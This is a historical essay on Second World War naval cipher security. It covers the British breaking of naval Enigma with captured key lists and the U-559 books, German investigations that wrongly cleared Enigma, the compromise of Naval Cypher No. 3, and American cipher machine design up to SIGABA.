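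Alan Turing, the mathematician who led the attack on naval Enigma at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking headquarters, had worked out this procedure by the end of 1939. He studied about a hundred messages from May 1937 whose settings were known. But Copeland explains in *Enigma* that the discovery was no help in reading messages until Turing's section, Hut 8, knew what was in the tables.

The tables mattered because the British had so few bombes. Three rotors chosen from eight can go into the machine in 336 orders, compared with 60 for the army. At about 50 runs a day, one bombe needed nearly a week to test every order. Turing devised a way to rule most of them out first, called Banburismus after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the sheets it used. Suppose two operators use the groups YLA and YLG on the same day. Each types his group at the same basic position, so the first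 two letters come out the same, and the messages start with the left-hand and middle rotors in identical positions and the right-hand rotors at most 25 places apart. If a codebreaker writes one message beneath the other and slides it along, at one offset both have gone through the same substitutions. Matching letters line up more often there than they would by chance, because some letters are much more common than others in German.

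Hut 8 could combine the offsets from many pairs of messages to work out which rotors were probably in the right-hand and middle positions. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, reports that this cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between three and 60. The method needed about 400 messages a day, though 300 could be enough. Without the bigram tables, Hut 8 could not tell which messages had similar groups, so the method also depended on having them. The navy replaced the tables only occasionally. The four sets it introduced between July 1940 and March 1943 lasted about eleven, five, fifteen and sixteen months.

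The codebreakers also lacked cribs, stretches of probable plain text to test on the bombes. They had seen so few deciphered naval messages that they did not know what the German navy normally wrote. Bletchley's naval section supplied the guesses, and so many were bad that its "certain cribs" became a standing joke in Hut 8.

### From Schiff 26 to the Lauenburg

The first useful papers came from Schiff 26, a German trawler sailing to Narvik with munitions under a false Dutch name. HMS *Griffin* captured her on 26 April 1940. A loose scrap of paper, which the British at first overlooked, gave the plugboard connections and basic rotor position for 23 and 24 April. A log contained the plain text of signals for the next two days. The British matched the plain text for the 26th with the enciphered signals to find that day's key. The German navy used the same rotors and ring positions for two days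 at a time, which helped them find the key for the 27th as well. The British read six days' traffic, from 22 to 27 April, but only weeks or months afterwards.

The British might have gained more from the ship, but somebody looted her before naval intelligence could search her carefully. Frank Birch, head of Bletchley's naval section, wrote after the war that Hut 8 might have read naval Enigma continuously from May 1940 if the looting had not happened. Erskine thinks this is speculative but reasonable. The capture was also meant to be secret, but most of the sailors at the Scapa Flow naval base heard about it.

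Hut 8 then went ten months without another set of keys. To get one, Ian Fleming of naval intelligence planned to crash a captured German bomber in the Channel and have its crew overpower the rescue boat. When the Admiralty cancelled the operation, Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn came to see Birch "like undertakers cheated of a nice corpse". Erskine calls the scheme hare-brained and says it might have prompted the Germans to tighten Enigma's security.

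On 4 March 1941 British forces raiding the Lofoten Islands, off Norway, boarded the trawler *Krebs* and took the key list for February. The list had expired four days earlier, but like Schmidt's old key lists, it helped codebreakers work out something still in use, in this case the bigram tables. Most of the February messages contained the word EINS ("one"), so Hut 8 enciphered EINS at all 16,900 rotor positions, using each day's key, and searched the traffic for the results. If EINS produced XIDP at one position and XIDP appeared in a message, a codebreaker set up a machine at that position and tried to decipher what followed. About one match in four produced German text. Each success revealed a message's starting position, from which Hut 8 could work out up to three entries in the bigram tables. Hut 8 reconstructed the tables by reading a month of old messages in this way. Few of the decrypts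 reached the Admiralty in time to affect operations.

To read messages as they arrived, the British needed keys that had not yet come into force. Harry Hinsley, a member of the naval section, had noticed that Germany's weather trawlers carried the same keys as the U-boats, although they sailed alone and almost unprotected. He reasoned that a crew under attack would throw the current keys overboard but might forget next month's in the safe. HMS *Somali* boarded the weather ship *München* on 7 May, and the search party found the keys for June. On 1 June the Admiralty received its first translated signal of the month within a few hours of the Germans sending it. Copeland reports that U-boats in the North Atlantic did not sight a single convoy for the first 23 days of June. This was largely because of the decrypts, but there were also only about 20 U-boats in the area to avoid.

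Two days after the capture of the *München*, a corvette's depth charges forced U-110 to the surface south of Iceland. Her crew abandoned her without destroying the cipher material, and a party from HMS *Bulldog* took the Enigma and many documents. Historians disagree about how much the haul was worth. Copeland considers it of minor importance to Hut 8, which had already reconstructed the bigram tables found aboard. Erskine says the indicator book greatly helped the development of Banburismus. Erskine's list of the documents supports a higher estimate than Copeland's. The tables did duplicate what Hut 8 had, and they went out of use five weeks later. The June general keys duplicated the *München*'s. But the haul also included the keys for April, of which Hut 8 had solved only nine days, the extra keys for officers' messages, none of which the British had read before, and the codebook U-boats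 used for their short signals.

The papers included an emergency procedure for use when the navy suspected a compromise. On receiving a code word, operators were to alter their daily keys by adding numbers to the rotor order, ring settings and plugboard connections. Erskine says this gave the codebreakers little trouble. Because the new key was derived from the original, codebreakers who had the original needed to test only eight rotor orders and 26 plugboard combinations to find the new one.

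On 15 June the navy issued new bigram tables. The British boarded a second weather ship, the *Lauenburg*, on 28 June, and her July keys reached Bletchley on 2 July. With two months of keys, Hut 8 could reconstruct the new tables as easily as the old ones. Erskine estimates that the captured keys let Hut 8 read the main naval traffic promptly about two months earlier than it otherwise would have. By August it no longer depended on captured keys, partly because it had read enough German signals to make good guesses at the next ones. *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma*, on the website Codes and Ciphers, states that Hut 8 failed to break the home-waters cipher on only two days between then and the end of the war, 18 and 19 September.

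The German navy sent some notices in both Enigma and a simpler dockyard cipher that Bletchley could read, so the dockyard version gave Hut 8 the plain text of the Enigma one. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines to prompt such notices, because the Germans would have to announce when they had cleared a channel.

The British remained vulnerable to changes in the tables. When the Germans changed them again at the end of November 1941, every bombe at Bletchley had to work on a single day's key. The Germans had also replaced the indicator book, with its 17,576 groups. Turing was facing having to reconstruct it when the book and the new tables arrived on 1 January 1942. The British had captured both from a patrol boat, the *Geier*, off Norway six days earlier. The new tables stayed in use until March 1943.

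### The fourth rotor and the weather book

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a new four-rotor Enigma, with a cipher of their own that the British called Shark. Hut 8 had worked out the wiring of the new rotor in December 1941, but it could not read Shark for more than ten months after the cipher came into use.

The fourth rotor added less security than a full extra rotor would have. It could not change places with the other eight, so there were still only 336 rotor orders, and it did not turn while the operator enciphered a message. In effect it gave the machine 26 reflectors, and at one setting the new machine behaved like the old three-rotor model. But a three-rotor bombe would have needed 26 times as long to search all 26 settings, and Shark carried far too few messages for Banburismus, which would have needed about 7,800 a day.

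Copeland attributes the blackout to the fourth rotor. Erskine gives at least as much weight to a booklet that the navy had replaced on 20 January. U-boats used it to shorten their weather reports, because long transmissions helped the British locate them by radio direction-finding. A single letter could stand for a position, a temperature or a wind, so an entire report might be MZNFPED. The operator then enciphered those letters on Enigma. On shore, the navy deciphered and decoded the report, then rebroadcast the weather in a different cipher, which Bletchley had been breaking since February 1941. Bletchley could read the broadcast, look up the same observations in a copy of the weather book, and so recover the letters the U-boat had typed into its Enigma.

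The *München* had supplied the first edition of this book. The second edition ended the supply of cribs, so even a four-rotor bombe would have had nothing to test. The end of the blackout supports Erskine's view, because the British got back into Shark with a weather book and their old bombes.

On 30 October 1942 British ships forced U-559 to the surface near Port Said, Egypt, after a long attack. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, recovered the second edition of the weather book and a book of other short signals. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine sank while they were still trying to bring out equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma. Hut 8 did not need one, but the Admiralty had ordered crews to make every effort to capture an Enigma.

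The books reached Hut 8 on 24 November. After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers realised that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in its neutral position, which made the machine work like the old one. A search of 60 rotor orders therefore took about 17 hours instead of 442. Once the codebreakers had found the day's key from a weather report, they only had to try the fourth rotor's 26 positions to read ordinary messages. On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than twelve Atlantic U-boats. Erskine thinks that Shark decrypts probably saved between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December and January.

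The weather book was useful for only three months. When a third edition replaced it on 10 March 1943, Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that Shark might be unreadable for months. But Hut 8 was reading it again within nine days, thanks to the other book from U-559. U-boats used that book to report convoys, and because the British often knew where a convoy was, they could guess much of the report. They broke Shark for 90 of the next 112 days. Four-rotor bombes entered service that summer, and from September Hut 8 generally broke Shark within 24 hours.

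In July 1943 the Germans added an alternative fourth rotor. The British had already captured one in North Africa but hadn't sent it home because they thought Bletchley had all the rotors it needed. Hut 8 broke one day's key on 19 July and used it to work out the rotor's wiring. The British lost less than three weeks by leaving the captured rotor in North Africa.

All this depended on the Germans not finding out about the captures. The Admiralty instructed crews to conceal them, if necessary by sinking the captured ship. During the 1942 blackout, the British apparently decided against a special raid for Shark documents because it might have lost them access to the home-waters cipher, which they could still read.

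### What the other side took

A declassified history published by the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, records that German codebreakers were also reading a British naval cipher during the Norwegian campaign in the spring of 1940. They knew in advance about landing grounds and the arrival of transports at Harstad. When Norway surrendered in June, the Germans captured many documents, including a British naval code that the Norwegians had been using. The British had also been careless with their own codebooks. An official *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* notes that they had used the Administrative Code heavily for about five years before the war, and had not enciphered it further for non-confidential signals. That gave the Germans a large sample of the unenciphered code to study before they faced the enciphered version.

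The German raider *Atlantis*, an armed ship disguised as a merchantman, took codebooks from the ships she attacked. In July 1940 she captured the *City of Bagdad*, which was carrying the code the British used for broadcasts to merchant ships. In November she shelled the *Automedon* near Sumatra, killing the officers on the bridge before anyone could destroy the secret papers. The boarding party took cipher tables for the merchant code and a British government assessment of how weak the Far East's defences were. The Germans passed the assessment to Japan. The code helped the Germans follow the routes and warnings the Admiralty sent to merchant ships, but they had to keep recovering the tables as the British changed them. Naval Enigma decrypts eventually helped the British find and sink the *Atlantis*.

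American military attachés used the Black Code, named for the colour of its binding. In September 1941 Italian agents with keys to the United States embassy in Rome opened the safe, photographed the codebook and its encipherment tables, and put everything back. The Italians and Germans were soon both reading the code, though historians differ on whether the Germans relied on Italian help or solved it independently. Their most valuable source was Colonel Bonner Fellers, the attaché in Cairo. The British let him see a great deal, and he reported their strength, losses and plans to Washington in detail. Rommel, who commanded the German forces in North Africa, often had the information within hours. In June 1942 Fellers reported that British raiders were about to attack Axis airfields, and the defenders were waiting for most of them. British decrypts of enemy traffic had pointed to a leak from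 Cairo, and the Americans changed the system at the end of the month.

Two Japanese losses show how much an owner gains by noticing that its codebooks may have been captured. In January 1943 two New Zealand warships drove the submarine I-1 onto a reef at Guadalcanal. The survivors buried some of its codebooks ashore but left others aboard. The Japanese knew the Allies could reach the wreck, tried and failed to destroy it from the air, and changed the codes they believed were compromised. American salvagers recovered material that was useful for studying the code system and reading old messages, but of limited use for reading current ones.

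A year later, an Australian soldier searching for mines near Sio, in New Guinea, found a metal trunk in a flooded pit. It contained the cipher library of the Japanese 20th Division, which the retreating troops had buried instead of burning. The library included codebooks for the army's main system and the tables of numbers used to encipher the code groups. Allied codebreakers dried the pages and within weeks were reading far more of the army's messages. The Japanese evidently did not know about the loss and kept using the system. The decrypts helped General MacArthur plan his landing at Hollandia in April 1944, which bypassed the Japanese forces waiting further east.

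### Which losses hurt most?

| Item | Design or key | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| SKM codebook, *Magdeburg*, 1914 | Design | About three years, with keys worked out separately |
| Rotors VI and VII, U-33, and rotor VIII, 1940 | Design | To the end of the war, but useless alone |
| Settings and signal log, Schiff 26, 1940 | Key and matched messages | Six days of old traffic |
| February key list, *Krebs*, 1941 | Key | Already expired, but exposed tables in force until June |
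| June and July key lists, *München* and *Lauenburg*, 1941 | Key | A month each |
| Weather book, first edition, *München*, 1941 | Design | Eight months |
| Indicator book, U-110, 1941 | Design | About six months |
| Bigram tables, *Geier*, 1941 | Design | Fourteen months |
| Weather book, second edition, U-559, 1942 | Design | Three months from the first break |
| Short signal book, U-559, 1942 | Design | At least to June 1943 |
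| Merchant-ship code and tables, *Atlantis*, 1940 | Both | The code outlasted individual tables |
| Black Code and tables, Rome, 1941 | Both | About nine months |
| Naval codebooks, I-1, 1943 | Mostly design | Short for current messages |
| Army codebooks and tables, Sio, 1944 | Both | Months |

Captured machine parts stayed useful longest but did the least harm. Germany could lose all eight naval rotors and still keep its messages secret, and the British could work out the wiring of a new rotor without capturing one. Captured books and tables did more harm because they were part of the design, but their owners treated them almost as keys, relying on their secrecy and then leaving them in service for months or years. Replacing them meant sending new ones to every ship at sea. The British could exploit a month's key list more quickly. Its value would have ended with the month, but the list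 also helped them reconstruct the tables and learn how German signals were worded.

The theft of the Black Code probably did the most immediate damage. The thieves obtained the current codebook and encipherment tables together, and the Americans still had their own copies and no reason to suspect anything. The loss of the SKM did harm for longer, though Room 40 had to keep recovering the keys.

The books from U-559 may have had the largest consequences, but that depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Erskine believes that without them the Allies would not have gained control of the Atlantic until the second half of 1943 at the earliest, and the invasion of France would probably have slipped to 1945. He doubts that the four-rotor bombes alone would have been enough to break Shark in June 1943. He also accepts that the U-boats would still have lost in the end, but with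 many more deaths.

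## Why did navies go on trusting ciphers that were being read?

The German navy repeatedly suspected that the enemy was reading its messages. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and from January 1943 the whole navy, raised the question several times, and staff officers investigated and cleared Enigma each time. Erhard Maertens, head of the navy's communications service from June 1941 to May 1943, led the most important inquiries. He and his colleagues kept asking whether the British had captured a set of keys, but from August 1941 the codebreakers in Hut 8 could usually work out the keys without capturing them.

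### Four unlikely events

In the spring of 1940 the navy lost eight destroyers and the submarine U-13, and Ludwig Stummel, a communications officer, looked into the losses. Dönitz wanted to know whether the British had learned enough from U-13 to steer a convoy out of his way. Maertens replied on Stummel's behalf that four things would all have to have happened:

1. The crew had neither destroyed the Enigma nor changed its settings.
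2. The water-soluble ink on the secret papers had failed to run.
3. The enemy had worked out how the machine's settings differed from those on the key list.
4. The Admiralty had read the relevant messages and understood them well enough to divert the convoy.

Maertens thought each of these unlikely and the combination impossible. The navy sent aircraft to bomb the wreck, and one crew saw buoys still marking the site, which suggested that nobody had raised the submarine. Maertens was right about U-13, since the British recovered no Enigma material from her, but the same reasoning would have reassured him just as much if they had.

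The events on his list are linked. A crew that panics and leaves the machine intact will probably leave the papers dry too. Suppose the enemy boards 100 submarines and the crew panics in ten of them. Of those ten crews, nine leave the machine intact, nine leave the papers dry, and nine leave the settings unchanged. Each mistake also happens once among the 90 calm crews, so it happens in ten of the 100 boardings.

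An investigator who treats the three mistakes as independent will calculate the chance of all three as 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. But among the ten panicking crews, all three happen together about 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.3 times, so the real risk is about 7 in 100, more than 70 times his estimate. Over ten boardings, the chance of at least one complete loss is about 53 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent he would have expected.

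The fourth event is hardly a separate condition, because an enemy with the machine and the current keys can read the messages. Maertens's list also covered only one way of losing the secret, and however unlikely that was, the British might still have solved the cipher by analysis.

### The keyword

After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, Kurt Fricke, chief of the Naval War Staff, held another inquiry, and the navy tightened several Enigma procedures. From June, U-boat commanders received a keyword by word of mouth and used it to alter the printed settings. This *Stichwort* (keyword) procedure was a form of the emergency procedure that the British had found described in U-110's papers.

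*Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014) quotes a worked example from an internal British history. Every holder of an Enigma had a sealed envelope marked PERSEUS. When ordered, he opened it and found the word DANZIG. He turned its letters into numbers (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and added them to the day's key, going back to rotor I after rotor VIII and to A after Z.

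| Part of the key | What he added | Printed | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor order | D (4) to each rotor's number | 2, 7, 5 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Rings | A, N and Z, one to each letter | BYL | CML |
| Plugboard | I (9) to every letter | A/F, B/J, D/X | J/O, K/S, M/G |

Maertens regarded the keyword as another obstacle for an enemy who had captured the printed list. But the keyword shifted all three rotor numbers by the same amount, and all the plugboard letters by the same amount, so a codebreaker with the list had only 208 combinations to test. According to the British history, the procedure had "nuisance value".

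### U-570 and Tarrafal Bay

By September 1941 convoys were slipping past the U-boats' patrol lines, and Dönitz asked whether the cipher was at fault. The Naval War Staff told him on 19 September that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", but still began a full investigation. The Naval Submarine League has published a digest of Timothy Mulligan's 1985 study of the investigation's result.

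One of the incidents was the capture of U-570 in August. Her inexperienced captain had surrendered with a demoralised crew who had trained for only two months. Maertens wrote on 18 October that the enemy could not currently be reading the messages. On the next page he conceded that the British could be reading them if they had found the machine and all its papers intact, and had also got the keyword from a prisoner or from a copy that somebody had written down against orders. Because U-boats carried keys for two or three months ahead, the British might then be able to read messages until November.

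The staff nevertheless decided that the radio operators had had time to destroy the most important books, and British newspaper reports suggested the same. In December Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed this. According to the Naval Submarine League, the source may have been a coded letter from a prisoner, but British intelligence may also have let the message through or planted it. The British had in fact found enciphered signals aboard together with their German texts. A frightened, half-trained crew might well make all the mistakes that Maertens considered unlikely at once.

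On 23 September, U-111 sent a message arranging to meet other U-boats in Tarrafal Bay, a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. The British read the message and sent a submarine, HMS *Clyde*, which surprised U-111 and U-67 there four days later, but its attack failed. Dönitz told the staff that either the enemy had the cipher or there was a traitor. Maertens acknowledged that the British would have tried to disrupt the meeting if they had read the message, but he couldn't believe that they would have bungled such a good opportunity. The staff thought that the British would have sent more than one submarine to trap three U-boats, and that this one was probably just checking places where U-boats might refuel.

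A rough calculation shows how much the ambush should have mattered. Suppose that before it, Maertens would have put the chance of a broken cipher at 1 in 100. Suppose also that a British submarine would turn up at such a meeting one time in five if the British had read the message, and one time in 500 if they had not. In 10,000 similar cases, the 100 with a broken cipher would produce 20 ambushes, and the other 9,900 would also produce about 20. So after a single ambush, the chance of a broken cipher would be about 1 in 2. The weak point is the figure of one in 500. By attributing the ambush to routine reconnaissance, the staff were in effect arguing that this figure was too low, and they could have tested that by counting how often British submarines had visited other remote anchorages.

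The remaining two cases came from British signals that the Germans had deciphered. A message of 6 September described U-boats heading for the South Atlantic, although the boats were supposed to have kept radio silence. The investigators found that three of them had radioed their positions west of Spain and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker. On 17 September the British had rerouted ships near St Paul Rocks, in mid-Atlantic, as if they knew where the U-boats were patrolling. The staff attributed this to sightings, air reconnaissance, efficient staff work and direction finding, in which several shore stations take bearings on a transmission to locate the sender.

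None of these explanations was absurd, but the cipher was safe only if the staff was right about all four cases. Maertens was willing to multiply the small probabilities of the events that a compromise would have required, but nobody seems to have done the same for the coincidences that must have occurred if the cipher was secure. Those coincidences were also linked, since good direction finding could have explained more than one of them.

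On 24 October Maertens wrote to Dönitz that "our cipher does not appear to be broken". That month the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after they were sent, and all 15 Allied convoys evaded the patrol lines.

The staff took the danger of spies more seriously. Too many naval offices could read U-boat traffic, so the navy limited a new cipher, Triton, to eight commands and six U-boat flotillas. Hut 8, which called the cipher Shark, could not read it for most of 1942. The inquiry hastened the change to Triton, which was meant mainly to guard against traitors but also helped to keep out the codebreakers.

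### Radar, agents and a warning from Washington

In early 1943 convoys were avoiding the U-boats again, and Maertens investigated again, this time with new evidence for other explanations. The Germans had found papers showing that the French Resistance was reporting U-boat departures, and had just recovered a British airborne radar set that worked on a wavelength U-boats could not detect. Maertens cleared Enigma. Dönitz accepted his verdict and wrote in his war diary that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the enemy seemed to be locating the U-boats mainly by airborne radar.

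Radar could explain how an aircraft found a surfaced U-boat, but it did not explain well why a convoy was diverted around a patrol line that no aircraft had been near. At that time, the Royal Air Force was also using the new radar for surprise attacks only in the Bay of Biscay. Dönitz's doubtful cases were therefore the most worth examining. But the U-boats' great success against the convoys in March restored his confidence, and after their heavy defeat in May he concentrated on countering radar.

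On 10 August 1943 German intelligence in Switzerland reported that the Allies had been reading all orders to U-boats for several months. The source was a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article from the NSA's files, reports that Allied forces had also turned up at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August. The German navy admitted that the enemy had almost certainly read its messages for a short time that year, but held that this was possible only if the enemy had obtained all the cipher material and the keyword. Its security department responded by introducing a new keyword, Andromeda.

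In February and March 1944 the Allies sank two German supply ships in the Indian Ocean, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*. The commander of U-532, which had just been refuelling from the *Brake*, radioed: "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, followed the German response in the decrypts. Its *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* describes how headquarters sent out special settings based on crew members' names and service numbers, which a spy or an enemy with captured papers would not know. Investigators then concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction finding and analysing transmission patterns.

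Changing the key made sense if the old one had been stolen, but it did little against codebreakers who were solving each new key. The navy might have noticed this if it had checked whether its losses fell after a change.

### How the Allies supplied the other explanations

The investigators could always find another explanation, partly because the Allies supplied one. Ratcliff says in *Delusions of Intelligence* that the British often attributed decrypts to an imaginary agent in the German command, code-named Boniface. This hid the codebreaking from people on the Allied side. To hide it from the Germans as well, commanders were allowed to act on a decrypt only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a direction-finding fix. They often sent an aircraft over the target first so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it.

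Once this rule was in force, the Germans could not tell whether their messages were being read by asking whether an attack could have had another cause, because they would find one whether or not the Allies had read the message.

Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, concludes from the surviving German reports that the investigators used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious signs. Thimbleby (2015), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, blames confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, but warns that such errors are much easier to see in hindsight. Bias probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the enemy was fabricating some of the evidence.

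The Allies did not always follow their own rule, especially when they used decrypts to attack U-boats at their rendezvous. OP-20-G later counted 48 major rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. After each such use of decrypts, its analysts searched German traffic for signs of alarm. The Germans had no comparable way to check whether their precautions were working.

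### What the number of keys concealed

The Germans had a further reason to look for other explanations. Enigma's makers advertised it with enormous numbers, and in an age of punch cards, the number of substitutions it could produce seemed to promise extraordinary security (Ratcliff, 2003). Ratcliff's *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* argues that the Germans neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. The Poles and the British broke Enigma without having to try every possible key.

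When the German army occupied Poland in 1939, it captured decrypts of its own messages, and its cryptologists studied the Enigma machine again. They correctly saw that enciphering the message key twice was a weakness. But they judged that an attack would have needed either a special machine or a long punch-card operation, and Meyer reports that they doubted the Poles had managed "so great a task". In 1940 the army changed the procedure and increased the number of plugboard cords from six to ten. The Germans later questioned two Polish officers, who confirmed that Poland had broken the cipher but had been too senior to know how the mathematicians did it. A prisoner in North Africa also spoke of a large Allied "park" of punch-card equipment, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed this up.

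Meyer concludes that the navy apparently did not know about the Polish success, though he also reports that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations. If they did learn of it, it did not change their view of the machine.

### Naval Cypher No. 3

Maertens's communications service was meanwhile reading the enemy's messages. Its intercept branch, the B-Dienst (observation service), was part of an organisation of 5,000 to 6,000 people. A much smaller staff there was responsible for the security of Germany's own naval ciphers. The B-Dienst's greatest success was against Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British and Americans used for Atlantic convoys.

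No. 3 was an enciphered code. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that the Germans and Italians had copies of the codebook. They attacked the tables of secret numbers by finding messages that clerks had enciphered with the same stretch of a table.

Suppose two clerks add the same secret number, 5108, to the code groups 2734 and 3150. They send 7842 and 8258. The codebreaker doesn't know the secret number, but he can subtract one enciphered group from the other and get 416, which is also the difference between the original groups. He can then search the codebook for likely pairs of words whose groups differ by 416. Codebreakers who had the codebook could usually read part of the text from three overlapping messages, and sometimes from two. The Allies used the cipher so heavily that overlaps were common, and convoy messages followed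 standard forms that made the words easy to guess.

The cipher came into force in June 1941. navyhistory.au says that the B-Dienst read it throughout 1942 and was reading 80 per cent of messages by December, when extra British precautions shut the B-Dienst out until February 1943. After that, the B-Dienst sometimes read convoy orders 10 to 20 hours before the ships moved, though it had usually been slower before. OP-20-G's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a list the British compiled, gives delays of two to 20 days for six messages.

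The British were less confident than the Germans that their best ciphers were safe. The *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* records that in 1941 the Admiralty warned the fleet that it could no longer assume its high-grade systems were unbreakable, even if clerks followed the rules. Yet according to The Independent, when the Germans broke No. 3 in March 1942, Bletchley had assigned only two people to the security of British naval ciphers, one of whom was its busy head. They took five months to discover the break, and the navy kept using the cipher for about ten months after that.

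The Americans looked for signs in German operations that Allied ciphers were being read. On the evening of 18 February 1943, OP-20-G's Atlantic section saw U-boat headquarters abandon a search for one convoy and, within half an hour, rearrange three groups of submarines to catch another, ON 166. The section warned the American naval command on 26 February but could not prove that the Germans had read anything. A month later, a day after the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn east, a group of U-boats waiting for a north-eastbound convoy turned to look for an eastbound one. Nothing in the U-boats' own reports explained the change.

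The proof came in May, when the section deciphered a German message about convoy HX 237. After getting access to the American convoy files, it found the Allied dispatch behind the message. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* sets out the match:

| | Allied dispatch | German message |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 6 May | 21:30 GMT | 23:30 German summer time, the same moment |
| Position | 43°56′ N, 48°27′ W | 43°57′ N, 48°25′ W |
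| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |

The position the Germans gave for the convoy was simply the middle of the grid square that contained it. The British reached the same conclusion independently. The two navies introduced Naval Cypher No. 5 on 10 June 1943, two years after No. 3 entered service. OP-20-G confirmed only two compromises of the new cipher, in October and November.

### What would have exposed the leaks sooner?

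The Atlantic section could have proved its case earlier if it had been able to compare the German messages with the Allied dispatches. It did not receive the important routing orders, and communications between the two navies were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how many times a message had gone out, or in which ciphers. The best evidence was in German messages for officers only, which were enciphered twice and hard to read. As OP-20-G admits, people are naturally reluctant to order a complicated change of cipher without certain proof. The British might not have needed such proof if they had a replacement codebook ready to issue.

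The Germans had a harder job discovering that their cipher was being read, because the Allies usually took care not to repeat the contents of a decrypt. They got one good chance in March 1944, when they deciphered an Allied estimate of U-843's position and asked her commander when the enemy had seen him. He knew of no such occasion. The Allies had taken the position from one of his own messages, which they had deciphered. But because he had sent it by radio, headquarters could still suspect that the Allies had located him by direction finding.

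The navy could have removed that doubt by planting a message. It could have used a shore transmitter to announce a false rendezvous in Enigma, then sent a long-range aircraft to watch for an enemy patrol. There would have been no submarine to transmit or show up on radar, and no crew to gossip, so a patrol's arrival would have pointed to the cipher or to somebody with access to the message. The British might have chosen not to send a patrol, so the navy would have had to repeat the test several times.

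The German navy could also have asked its own codebreakers to attack Enigma. In 1944 it gave the task to a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein. Within a few months he showed that an enemy could find the key of the four-rotor machine from a short piece of guessed text. The text had to be 25 letters long according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy*, and 50 according to Meyer. The navy ordered changes to the rotors, but too late to affect the war.

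## How did armed forces prepare to lose their own machines?

The German navy did not ask its own codebreakers to attack Enigma until 1944, but the US Army ran a similar test in the mid-1930s. Its Signal Corps Laboratories had spent $2,000 developing a small mechanical cipher machine for use in the field. The head of the Signal Intelligence Service, the Army's codebreaking office, enciphered two short messages on it with settings he chose himself. His technical director, William Friedman, then gave the messages and the machine to two assistants. Friedman (1965) explains in *Six Lectures on Cryptology* that he included the machine because the Army had to assume that an enemy would capture some in the field. The assistants solved one message in about 20 minutes and the other in 35, and the Army abandoned the design.

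Friedman wanted codebreakers to guide the invention of ciphers because inventors and officials were poor judges of them. In 1918 American military intelligence had called a new telegraph cipher "absolutely indecipherable". The next year the Army sent about 150 messages from one day's traffic to the private laboratory where Friedman worked. Two months later the laboratory replied with messages enciphered in the Army's own key.

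Some machines entered service without passing such a test, however. The Army adopted a Swedish design, the Hagelin, as its field machine and called it the M-209. Friedman advised against it because, if two operators used the same stretch of key, a codebreaker could solve their messages, recover the machine's settings and read everything else sent that day, including messages from operators who had made no mistake. His superiors overruled him, and he later thought they were right because the Army had nothing better. A typewriter company made more than 100,000 of the machines, and the Germans, Italians and Japanese all solved a good deal of the traffic.

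### Rotors that moved other rotors

The Army wanted its higher headquarters to have a machine that would resist a much more determined attack. In the 1920s Friedman had solved ten test messages from a rotor machine built by Edward Hebern, a Californian inventor, without knowing how the rotors were wired. According to *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), he succeeded because the rotors moved regularly. While one rotor turned, he could treat the rest of the machine as a constant, much as Rejewski later did with the middle section of Enigma.

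Friedman decided that the rotors had to move irregularly and that the pattern should come from outside the machine. Around 1926 he thought of using a paper tape punched with random holes. Each row had five places, one per rotor, and the holes determined which rotors moved. The tape was part of the key, so an enemy who captured a machine without its tape would not know how the rotors had moved.

His assistant Frank Rowlett had to make the tapes, and came to hate them. Every station on a network needed the same large stock, and operators might tear a tape or, when tired, run the same stretch twice. Rowlett proposed a second bank of rotors to generate the movements instead. Friedman turned him down for months because, according to Mucklow, he believed that a machine that determined its own stepping violated Kerckhoffs's second requirement. When Rowlett finally threatened to go over his head,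 Friedman heard him out, and he arrived the next morning enthusiastic about the idea.

Friedman had been reading the requirement too strictly. Operators would arrange and set Rowlett's extra rotors according to a key list, so the pattern of movement would depend on the key even if an enemy knew the wiring. The list was also far easier to replace than rolls of tape, because a single printed sheet held a month's settings.

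The Army had no money left to build the machine, so it shared the idea with the Navy, which developed it. The Army called the result SIGABA and the Navy called it the ECM Mark II. It had 15 rotors in three banks of five, and only the cipher rotors enciphered the message. The other two banks decided how the cipher rotors moved. Each time the operator pressed a key:

1. Four electric currents entered the control rotors, three of which turned like the wheels of an odometer, and came out scrambled.
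2. The control rotors' 26 outputs, bundled into nine wires, fed the five smaller index rotors, which stayed still during the message and scrambled the currents again.
3. The outputs of the index rotors, joined in pairs, led to five wires, one for each cipher rotor. Every cipher rotor with a live wire moved one place.

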